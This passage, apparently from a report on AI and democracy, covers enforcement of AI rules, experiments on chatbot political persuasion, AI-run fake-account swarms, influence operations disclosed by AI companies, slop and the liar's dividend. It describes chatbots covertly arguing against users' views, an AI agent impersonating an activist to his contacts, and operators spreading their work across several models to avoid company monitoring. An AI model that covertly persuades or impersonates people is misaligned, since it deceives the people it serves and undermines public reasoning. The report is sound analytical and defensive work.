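The signing also left enforcement undecided. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, spoke of "consequences" for companies that break the accord but didn't name any, and Trump suggested a ten-person oversight committee without defining its membership, timetable or powers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would define, among other things, how companies report incidents. When Görgen wrote on 1 October, it was unclear whether the accord would absorb this body or exist alongside it.

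### What governments can still enforce

Several governments have powers they can use without a company's consent. POGO notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, recently sent civil subpoenas in its AI inquiry. Axios reported in October that the agency had since demanded testimony (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

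The European Union has stronger powers on paper. The Next Web reported in August (*The EU can now inspect AI models*) that the European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. It applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which weakens the complaint that safety rules harm small competitors. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, an eighth of what Leading the Future spent against one of the legislators who wrote the law. The duty to report will probably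 matter more to the companies than the fine, because a public record of incidents could lead to lawsuits and new laws.

Congress has been slower. Members have introduced at least 99 AI-related bills in the current session, according to a count by the American Action Forum, a nonprofit, that POGO cites. The Forum classes about half of them as attempts to reduce harms from AI, but bills have no legal force until they pass.

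AI companies have not captured the US government. They lost the 2025 vote on state AI laws and most of their competitive races in 2026, and the Pentagon could expel a leading developer from its supply chain. But the government's ability to hurt a company does not amount to democratic control over it. The Pentagon used its power to punish a company for refusing two uses of its product, and there are still no binding federal safety rules, which would serve the public more directly.

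### Other suppliers, open models and public drafting

The simplest protection against dependence is to buy from several companies. In the earlier example, the tax office could threaten to move its letters to another company if it had already tested a second model and kept its records in a format both could use. This works less well if both models run on the same cloud service or the same scarce chips. Having many suppliers also weakens companies as a check on the state, because a government can choose the one that sets the fewest limits.

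Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model so that others can download, run and modify it, and no supplier can withdraw it afterwards. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that one capable country could adapt such a model for a whole region, sparing its neighbours the expense of doing so themselves. A state using the model would still need chips, and agencies tend to prefer the support and guarantees of commercial products. Someone would also have to decide whose values the adapted model should follow.

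Some open-weight models now approach the performance of the leading closed ones, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note, so a tax office would probably lose little by using one to answer letters. But open models have their own defaults, so a European ministry that replaced an American model with a Chinese one and left it unchanged would be exchanging an American company's values for a Chinese company's. And a leader who wanted to use an open model for mass surveillance would not need a supplier's permission.

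Another approach is to let the public help write the specification. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite experiments in which representative groups of citizens deliberated over a set of rules, and researchers trained a model to follow them. These models were about as safe as ones trained on the developer's rules, and they showed less bias. This is encouraging evidence that ordinary people can write workable rules, but it doesn't show that a developer would keep to them when they became expensive. One set of rules also would not suit every country. Public drafting would shift more power if a legislature required it for the models that public agencies use, and if independent testers could check whether those models followed the rules.

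## Political persuasion and coordinated fake accounts

A company that runs a popular chatbot could try to sway voters as well as the officials who buy its products. A campaign or a foreign government could try the same with someone else's model. The chatbot might argue with voters one at a time, or write posts for thousands of fake accounts to make an opinion look more common than it is. In experiments, AI has become better than expert humans at changing people's minds in a text conversation. There is much less evidence that it can do this in ordinary life, where people aren't paid to talk about politics.

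### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, so a 10-point effect means that people who talked to the AI rated their agreement 10 points higher, on average, than the control group did.

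A conversation of about nine minutes with GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model. One likely reason is that a chatbot can respond to each person's concerns. If someone thinks a new railway will cost too much, for example, a chatbot can discuss the cost, while a leaflet might only cover journey times.

The number of factual claims mattered even more. The researchers gave the models eight strategies, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. Offering facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

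The claims could persuade people without being true. When one version of GPT-4o focused on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. But a model explicitly told to invent evidence was no more persuasive than one that wasn't. The falsehoods therefore seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason the claims persuade people.

Developers can also train a model to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from roughly 6 points to 9, making it about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Restrictions on the largest commercial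 models would do little to stop someone who used this method on a small model they had downloaded.

Tailoring arguments to the listener, which many people fear most, added only 0.43 points. The best-known evidence that tailoring matters more is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people held short online debates with each other or with GPT-4. Some opponents knew the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than those who debated a human without it. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than the human 64% of the time, a smaller advantage than the 81% figure suggests.

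Personal data seemed to make GPT-4 more persuasive, since GPT-4 without it did not reliably beat humans, but a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without the data supports this only weakly. The original article reported a statistically significant difference, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a calculation error, and the corrected difference is not significant (P = 0.07). Each condition had only 150 debates, so a real benefit could easily have gone undetected. The much larger British experiments are better evidence, and they suggest that tailoring helps a little.

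### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade for sport or for a living. Across four experiments, 6,923 people chatted by text without being told whether their partner was human. The control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points further. Nineteen professional canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, and AI moved it 5.9 points further. In a separate experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence,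 compared with about 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

AI's advantage came largely from how fast it writes. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered within a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since received eight hours of coaching. This fits the earlier finding about factual claims, because a slower AI makes fewer of them. The result also suggests that AI might lose much of its lead in a spoken conversation, where nobody can take in 300 words in a second. The experiment may overstate the lead in text too, because participants couldn't paste in prepared answers, which a campaign worker would do.

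Whether participants felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

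### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In May 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company trying to influence its users would presumably be subtler. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a subtler approach would work.

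The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for another eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It did this only when there was a natural opening, and at most once per conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, but one finished with a single conversation in which an AI argued openly against the user's view. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it fits into everyday talk about jobs and money.

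Eight weeks of hidden argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 1-point effect could well be zero, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. A more sensitive three-question index did show a small effect, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

The gap is partly explained by how seldom basic income came up. The chatbot mentioned it in 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics halfway through. But the hidden instruction still raised the share of people who heard the chatbot's argument by about 50 percentage points. If those people had changed their views as much as the people in the open conversation, the average effect would have been about half as large as the open conversation's,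 but it was only a tenth as large.

The arguments must therefore have been much weaker. A hidden argument contained about 54 words on basic income, while the open conversation contained about 212. AI persuades best by giving many facts, and a passing remark has no room for them. Repetition didn't make up for this. People whose habits gave the chatbot the most chances to slip in an argument received more than twice as many arguments as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

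Timing probably widened the gap too. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but some of the hidden arguments were weeks old when their effect was measured. Among people who had given the chatbot an opportunity to argue in the last 24 hours, the effect of the hidden arguments was about three times the average, though these people may have differed from the rest in other ways. Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned follow-up, so nobody knows how much of the 21 points lasted. If the effect faded as fast as those in the expert experiments, about 3 points would have remained after ten months, which is still more than the hidden arguments achieved, but by a much smaller margin.

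A company could make its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, but more users would notice. Even in this restrained version, users were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial cost that would discourage manipulation, but the deterrent seems weak because the differences were small and people trusted and used the chatbot about as much as before.

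### From an experiment to an election

Suppose a campaign's chatbot talks to 2% of voters and persuades 10% of those it talks to to switch sides, and a third of those switches last until election day. In an election with a million voters, 20,000 people would talk to the chatbot, 2,000 would switch, and about 670, or just under 0.07% of all voters, would stay switched until they voted. The gap between two candidates would change by about 1,330 votes, because each switch takes a vote from one and gives it to the other. This could decide a very close race, but not most races.

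Assuming that a third of the effect lasts is reasonable for a conversation a few weeks before the vote, since between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month in the 2025 experiments. For a conversation ten months earlier, the result would be closer to 0.03 points. Treating a 10-point effect as 10 votes in every 100 probably overstates the chatbot's effect on votes, because the experiments mostly measured opinions about policies, and someone can change their mind about rail fares but still vote for the same party.

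Reach is the hardest number to increase. Talking to 20,000 voters for nine minutes each takes 3,000 hours, which AI can supply much more easily than canvassers can, but the voters still have to agree to spend the time. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's count for the last week of September 2026, as the midterm elections approached. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% were requests for advice on how to vote. The share of people who ever ask is higher, because most users have many conversations, but a campaign could use this only if they asked a chatbot that somebody had set up to persuade them.

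Campaigns on both sides can also use the same tools. If opposing chatbots are equally persuasive and reach similar numbers of voters, much of their effect should cancel out. The advantage would go to whichever side had the better model, or to the developer, who can decide which positions its models will argue for.

### Swarms of fake accounts

Fake accounts can influence people without having long conversations with them. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate with each other and adjust what they write based on how people react. One operator might run thousands of these agents.

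Older networks of fake accounts tended to repeat the same script at the same time, which is how platforms caught them. AI agents in a swarm could each write in a different style and follow a different daily schedule. They could join a gardening group or a local parents' forum, take part for months and bring up politics only occasionally. They could test many versions of a message and spread whichever got the biggest response.

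The most immediate danger is a false impression of consensus. If 20 residents are discussing a planned wind farm in a town forum and 12 oppose it, adding 30 fake accounts that all oppose it raises apparent opposition from 60% to 84%. Some residents may change their minds because so many neighbours appear to agree, without having heard a better argument, and some supporters may stop posting because they think they are alone. The town council may also misjudge what residents want.

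Schroeder and colleagues warn of other harms. Swarms could drive a politician or journalist out of public life with harassment that looks like spontaneous public anger. They could also fill the web with invented discussions that later AI models are trained on. Exposing a swarm might help its operator, because people who learn that many accounts are fake may start to dismiss real ones.

This is a forecast, and the paper's own account of past operations gives some reason to doubt it. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues blame reliance on human labour, blunt messages and slow adjustment, all problems that AI could reduce. It's less clear how AI would reach the other 99% of users. They also note that a swarm needs measurable feedback to improve. Likes and replies are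 easy to count, but votes are secret, so a swarm could become very good at collecting likes without changing how anyone votes.

### What companies have found

An influence operation is a coordinated, disguised attempt to change what a public believes or does. OpenAI's first report on the subject, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), found that its models had not significantly increased the audience of the operations the company stopped. Ben Nimmo, who investigates such operations at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that people can generate content but will struggle without a credible way to reach an audience.

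By October 2026 some operators had found a way to reach readers without building a following. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes two cases, from Iran and Russia. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to support seven invented Western journalists, who placed nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Langmoen's *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media* reports that some of the articles appeared in American media. The operators relied on the readers of the outlets that accepted their work. AI helped them write more, and in fluent English, but editors still had to accept the articles.

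The Russian operators ran a front organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. OpenAI put it in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had never before disrupted an operation at that level. Yet AI seems to have played a fairly small part. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, though they also produced fake leaked documents. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of the published material was original research by local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians.

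Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that look more like swarms. A commercial platform linked to a technology company in Istanbul managed about 1,000 fake accounts aimed at voters in Malaysia, and its operators used Claude to build it. In another case, people linked to an Iranian opposition group had an AI agent imitate a real activist. The agent read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to learn his style and then talked politics with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise AI was involved. This case deserves more attention than its size suggests, because the experiments tested AI only on strangers, and people may be more easily persuaded by someone they know.

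| Predicted feature of a swarm | Closest case found | How it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identities | An AI agent posed as an activist with his contacts. | It copied one real person, and people directed it. |
| Coordination | One platform managed about 1,000 accounts in Malaysia. | Human operators decided whom to support and attack. |
| Adaptation to feedback | The Malaysian platform tracked likes and views. | Anthropic doesn't report that agents changed their messages by themselves. |
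| False consensus | Someone requested a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. | Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign spread into real communities. |

Other operations have used AI to write more without finding many readers. One man in Bangladesh produced at least 300 false stories supporting a party that had lost power. Anthropic saw matching videos on several channels but no evidence of a wider audience. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* reported that accounts probably based in China had used ChatGPT to write posts against American data centres. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT*, they "achieved basically nothing". Many Americans oppose data centres for their own reasons, as the local votes in November showed. OpenAI needs data centres, so it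 has an interest in reports that make this opposition look foreign.

### How operators get caught

AI companies have found the operations they disclosed mainly by monitoring what people ask their chatbots. Anthropic's own monitoring led it to the Malaysian platform and the Bangladeshi stories. Anthropic also identified three accounts working for Iranian state bodies. Their users had hidden their locations but repeatedly named their employers and jobs to Claude. Cyber Security News reports that OpenAI found another Russian operation, which promoted a supposed expert community called the International Burke Institute, by tracing AI-generated posts back to a network.

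This works less well when operators use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write instructions for other companies' video generators, so no single company saw the whole campaign. It works even less well when operators run a model on their own computers. OpenAI learned of one Chinese effort because somebody asked ChatGPT to edit its progress reports. The effort involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models run on the operators' own computers, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Details Chinese State-Linked AI Operation Targeting Dissidents and Foreign Officials*.

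Banning an account doesn't end an operation either. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes an operation, probably linked to Iran, that OpenAI stopped in August 2024 but that was soon posting comments again under the names of invented British, Irish and American residents. Schroeder and colleagues want social media platforms to monitor accounts continuously for suspicious coordination and let outsiders audit the results. Platforms can do this whichever model wrote the posts. But real people coordinate too, so a detector that catches a carefully run swarm of fake accounts may also flag a tenants' association whose members all post on the same evening.

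### Is the threat overstated or understated?

The argument that this threat is overstated is that few people give political persuasion by AI much attention. The large effects were found in people who were paid to take part and who read long, dense replies. In ordinary use, few people raise politics with a chatbot, and those who do are probably the most politically engaged, whose views are the hardest to change. Most of the disclosed operations attracted few readers, and the one that OpenAI ranked highest relied heavily on human staff. The argument is strong for a campaign or foreign government that has to find its own audience.

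It is weaker for a company whose chatbot already has an audience. Suppose half of all voters use the same chatbot, and hidden persuasion moves each of them by 1 point. The average change across all voters is 0.5 points, about seven times the campaign's effect in the earlier example, even though the campaign's conversations were far more persuasive. The 1-point estimate is uncertain. It may be too high, because it comes from an issue on which opinions should be easy to move. It may also be too low, because Velez and colleagues gave their chatbot only a short written instruction and told it to hold back. A company could train its model to persuade, keep going for years and wait for more people to start asking about elections.

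The experiments also measure whether people changed their minds, which may be the wrong outcome. A swarm could do harm by making supporters of a policy feel outnumbered or by driving a candidate out of a race, and none of the experiments tests for either. The record of disclosed operations is incomplete too, because it includes only those that a company noticed and chose to publish.

Hidden persuasion by a chatbot has to appear in its answers, so Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors regularly check how chatbots respond to the same questions. This would probably catch a chatbot that started to favour one party with everyone. It could miss one like theirs, which argued for basic income with some users and against it with others, depending on what each already believed. Auditors would need test accounts that express different political views and have a history of several weeks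 of ordinary conversation to detect this.

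## Cheap AI content and the cost of checking it

Most people who publish AI content in bulk want advertising money, not political influence, and a picture of Jesus made of shrimp can earn it as well as a false story about an election. Such content can still harm public reasoning, because it adds to what readers and journalists have to sort through. Producing something plausible now takes almost no effort, while checking it takes about as much as before, a difference called the verification gap.

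### What counts as slop

AI slop is low-quality AI-made content produced in bulk, usually for attention or advertising money. The term has no agreed definition, according to *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026), which describes a meeting at Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics. The participants sorted AI content by intent and harm, starting with useful and creative work, then slop such as memes and generic political messages. Election misinformation came next because its makers intend the harm, and scams and sexual images of people without their consent came last.

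Unlike disinformation, slop can succeed without anyone believing it, because it only has to be looked at. At the meeting, Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, suggested telling the two apart by asking whether it matters who made the content. It hardly matters which content farm posted the shrimp. It would matter a great deal if a foreign government posted something similar as part of an influence operation, and "slop" would then be the wrong word.

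Slop can be false without anyone meaning to deceive. Reuters Institute's *AI-generated slop is quietly conquering the internet* describes BNN Breaking, a Hong Kong news site that told its journalists to paraphrase other outlets' stories with AI. The site illustrated a report about an Irish broadcaster's trial for sexual misconduct with a photograph of Dave Fanning, a well-known presenter who had nothing to do with the case. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, calls the broader problem "careless speech", meaning confident text with small errors and missing details. Such errors are harder for readers to anticipate than a propagandist's lies because they follow no agenda.

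Some content that looks like slop is valuable. After Venezuela's disputed election in 2024, media organisations used AI-generated presenters to read the work of human reporters, which helped protect the reporters from the government.

### Who gets paid

In December 2025, a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso used a smartphone and OpenAI's video model Sora 2 to make a fake video of a coup in France. It got more than 12 million views on Facebook. Meta refused to remove it when the French president's office intervened, and President Macron's public complaint brought it more viewers. According to Weedon and colleagues, the teenager had shown little interest in politics. He had already tried motivational clips and videos of whales falling from the sky and a man turning into a snake. The coup video earned him €7, so he used his fame to sell lessons in AI video for about €10 an hour.

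Few people would have hired actors and an editor for a chance of earning €7, but once a video costs almost nothing to make, someone can post a hundred and needs only one to succeed. Platforms share advertising income with creators who attract views, and their ranking systems recommend whatever holds attention, so creators copy what worked last time. YouTube advertising reportedly brings in about $1 per 1,000 views in Pakistan and $5 to $7 in the United States, which gives creators in poorer countries a reason to make videos about American politics, whatever they think of it.

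Written news works in a similar way. The journalist Jean-Marc Manach found more than 8,300 AI-generated news sites in French, run by specialists in search rankings. Google Discover, which recommends articles to phone users, showed millions of people made-up stories from such sites, including one that French banknotes would cease to exist.

Fact-checkers can't keep up with AI-generated content. If an article takes a minute to generate and an hour to check, one person can produce enough in a day to keep 60 fact-checkers busy for a day. AI can speed up some checking, for instance by recognising a claim that someone has already debunked. It helps less with a new claim that a mayor took a bribe, because somebody still has to get the bank records and persuade witnesses to talk.

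### How much of the web is AI-made

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, an open archive of the web, and ran them through software designed to detect AI text.

Detectors flag some human writing and miss some AI writing, so the share of pages they flag is not the share that AI wrote. The researchers measured false alarms on pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text. The main detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. The researchers measured misses on texts known to be AI-written. In one large collection, the detector caught about 72% of the English texts but only 36% of those in other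 languages.

With these two error rates, the true share can be estimated:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the detector flagged 20% of English pages, for example, the estimate would be (0.20 − 0.045) / (0.72 − 0.045), or about 23%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version that treats different kinds of page separately, and got 22.9% to 24.4%. The real uncertainty is probably larger. Their second detector was hardly better than chance on actual web pages, so the result depends mainly on one detector. That detector's detection rate for other languages also comes from a single collection of texts, written by models from 2023.

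The 24% figure includes pages that a person wrote and AI polished, and many of these pages may be accurate and useful. It leaves out very short pages and most social media, where much of the slop is. It therefore measures how widely people use AI to write, but not how much of the web is slop or false.

The share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. However, the marketing firm Graphite found that the share among newly published English articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. The overall share can keep rising even so, as long as new pages contain more AI text than old ones. An audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 detected AI use in roughly 9%, mostly in small local outlets.

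Much larger numbers circulate, but they are poor evidence. *Dream machine* (2026) repeats a forecast that between 90% and 99% of online content will be AI-made or AI-assisted by 2030. The origin of the forecast is unclear, and at the current rate of growth the AI share of web pages would be about 56% in August 2030. *Dream machine* also cites a finding that bots account for 51% of web traffic, but this counts visits by software and doesn't measure how many pages AI wrote. A study by the marketing company Ahrefs, listed in the references of *DeGenTWeb* (2026), reported that 74% of new web pages include AI content, but that figure can't be applied to the web as a whole.

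### Why a careful reader accepts more fakes

Suppose a reader spots 80% of the fakes she sees and wrongly doubts 10% of genuine items. The table shows how she would judge 1,000 items in her feed if fakes became more common while her skill stayed the same.

| | Fakes are 5% of the feed | Fakes are 50% of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes she accepts | 10 of 50 | 100 of 500 |
| Genuine items she accepts | 855 of 950 | 450 of 500 |
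| Fakes among the items she accepts | about 1% | about 18% |
| Genuine items among those she doubts | about 70% | about 11% |

Almost one in five of the items she now accepts is false, even though she is no more gullible than before. To bring that share back to 1%, she would have to spot about 99% of fakes without doubting more genuine items than she does now, and a media literacy course probably couldn't teach her to do that.

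She could become more suspicious instead. If she caught 95% of fakes but rejected half of the genuine reports, fakes would fall to about 9% of what she accepts. But she would reject 250 true reports, five times as many as before. If she doubted everything, no fake would fool her, but she would not believe a true report that her mayor took a bribe.

The last row of the table shows why suspicion spreads. When fakes are rare, most of the items she doubts are genuine, but when half the feed is fake, about 89% of the items she doubts are fake. She can then reasonably take seriously a politician's claim that a damaging story is fake.

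### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. The tactic doesn't require AI. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos".

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians benefit from dismissing true stories about them as misinformation, using five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented reply from the politician. One version said that nobody can tell what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents for spreading a false story. In most of the experiments, the comparison group read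 no reply.

Both replies worked when participants had read about the scandal. In the two experiments that also used video, the replies raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations, which political psychologists consider a small to medium effect. In the first experiment, about 44% of participants opposed the politician when there was no reply, compared with 32% to 34% after a false claim of misinformation. Such claims also gained more support than an apology.

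Video was much harder to deny. Claiming that nobody can know what is true had no detectable effect on people who had watched a video of the scandal. Blaming opponents didn't help in February 2021 either, but in November 2022 it raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues suggest the change may have come because more people had heard of deepfakes by then, or because the recent elections had made participants more partisan.

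The false claims didn't reduce trust in the media or consistently stop people from believing in the scandal. Some supporters may only have wanted a reason to stay loyal. In a further experiment by the same researchers, a fact-check could cancel the politician's gain, but in practice someone needs time to do one.

A newer German experiment is less reassuring about video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people, mostly students, genuine footage of an American state politician slurring a speech. Participants rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7 if the politician called the video a deepfake, and about 3.0 if the politician apologised. However, an apology confirms the accusation, so it is a weaker comparison than silence. Only about a sixth of the difference was linked to people thinking the video was fake.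 The rest may be mainly because admitting to being drunk at work lowers a politician's ratings.

This evidence suggests that video still worked fairly well as proof in 2021 and 2022. It probably works less well now, because anyone with a phone can generate a convincing scene and voters know this.

### Newsrooms lose income as checking gets harder

News outlets, which do much of society's checking, are also losing readers. When a search engine answers a question with an AI summary, fewer people visit the newspaper that did the reporting, so it sells less advertising. Gorchinskaya reports in *Your AI butler will serve you “factslop”* that Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, has sued Google over such summaries. AI companies have paid some publishers for their work, mostly the largest ones. When Gorchinskaya helped judge grant applications from about six dozen small and medium-sized outlets,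 none had plans for AI beyond basic newsroom use.

Slop also competes with careful work for viewers. Pete Kelly, who runs a popular history channel on YouTube, told the news site 404 Media that a video that takes him six months now competes with inaccurate ones that take a day. Another history creator said his views had fallen by about 60% in a year and blamed AI. He may be right, but views also fall for other reasons.

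If advertising no longer pays for reporting, newspapers have to charge their readers, while slop remains free. Some people plausibly conclude that good information is becoming a paid product, but the evidence is mostly lawsuits and individual cases rather than figures for the whole industry. News organisations were also losing advertisers to social media long before chatbots, and public broadcasters still offer news for free. The worry is greatest for local reporting. When a newspaper exposes a corrupt mayor, even residents who don't subscribe benefit, so subscriptions alone tend to bring in too little money for such work.

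### How much of the flood people see

AI content does little harm if nobody reads it. Tony Stubblebine, the chief executive of the blogging platform Medium, said in 2024 that the vast majority of detectable AI stories in the site's raw topic feeds had no views. David Caswell, who advises news companies on AI, told the Reuters Institute that slop would end up like email spam, which still exists but mostly sits unread in a spam folder.

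The web data partly support this. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, compared with 11.6% of pages on the most connected ones. The two least connected groups of sites accounted for nearly four-fifths of the growth. On government sites, the figure was 5.8%. But links are only a rough guide to readership, because a site with few links can still reach millions of people through a recommendation feed.

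Sceptics also argue that demand drives misinformation more than supply does, because people look for stories that confirm what they feel, and there were already more of these than anyone could read. Schiff and colleagues cite research showing that fake news makes up a small part of most people's news diets. If so, making fake news cheaper to produce may mostly add to the stories nobody reads. The Sora app fits this view. OpenAI offered a feed made entirely of AI videos, but the number of users fell from about a million to under 500,000, and in March 2026 the company announced it would close the app.

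These arguments make a feed that is half fake unlikely for most people today. The 50% in the example is only illustrative, and nobody outside the platforms can measure the real share because companies restrict access to their data. But the demand argument assumes that people choose what they see. The people who watched the invented coup didn't search for it, and toddlers don't search for videos. A *New York Times* investigation of more than 1,000 short YouTube videos recommended to young children found that the algorithm heavily promoted AI-made ones. Cheap AI content matters most where a ranking system chooses what people see and where few other sources exist, as in a town without a newspaper.

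### Labels and signatures

Most of the transparency duties in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026). They require labels for chatbots, deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. Companies whose systems generate content must also add marks that software can read. The law firm Reed Smith notes that content from before August needs no label, and that systems already on the market had until 2 December, which has just passed, to add the marks. Breaches carry the same maximum fines as the Act's rules for general-purpose models, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The European Commission has published guidelines and endorsed a voluntary code of practice as a way to comply, according to the trade site Net Influencer.

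*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's text. But a content farm can run an open model that adds no marks, and creators already cover visible watermarks with their own logos. Labels also have limited effect even when readers see them. Research that Weedon and colleagues cite found that telling readers AI wrote a text changed who they thought the author was, but not how persuasive they found it.

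The alternative is to label genuine media. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, has suggested doing this with cameras that attach a digital signature, which shows where a recording came from and whether anyone has changed it. A guilty politician would then find it hard to deny a signed recording, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that unsigned recordings would become easier to deny.

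Suppose that 900 of 1,000 recordings are genuine and none has a signature. Each is then 90% likely to be genuine. If 80% of the genuine recordings gain signatures, 180 genuine recordings and 100 fakes remain unsigned, so an unsigned recording is only 64% likely to be genuine. This would hurt people with old phones and whistle-blowers who remove signatures because they could be identified by them. Signatures would work best if courts and newspapers kept other ways to confirm unsigned recordings, such as finding a second witness.

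### Detection and advertising money

Detectors are improving. In tests by Visokay and colleagues, the commercial detector Pangram 4 wrongly flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022. A platform could use a detector that good to find accounts that post AI content in bulk, but punishing an individual based on one result would still be risky. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a detector flagged nearly all of it, although the author denies using AI. Detectors also can't distinguish a false report from a true one that somebody translated with AI.

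Taking away the money is more promising, because most slop is made to earn it. In 2025 YouTube stopped sharing advertising revenue with channels that clearly use automation to mass-produce slop. The platform doesn't have to decide whether each video is true, and people can still post AI satire. The policy doesn't deter propagandists, who don't need the income, or people who earn their money elsewhere, as the teenager in Burkina Faso did from his lessons.

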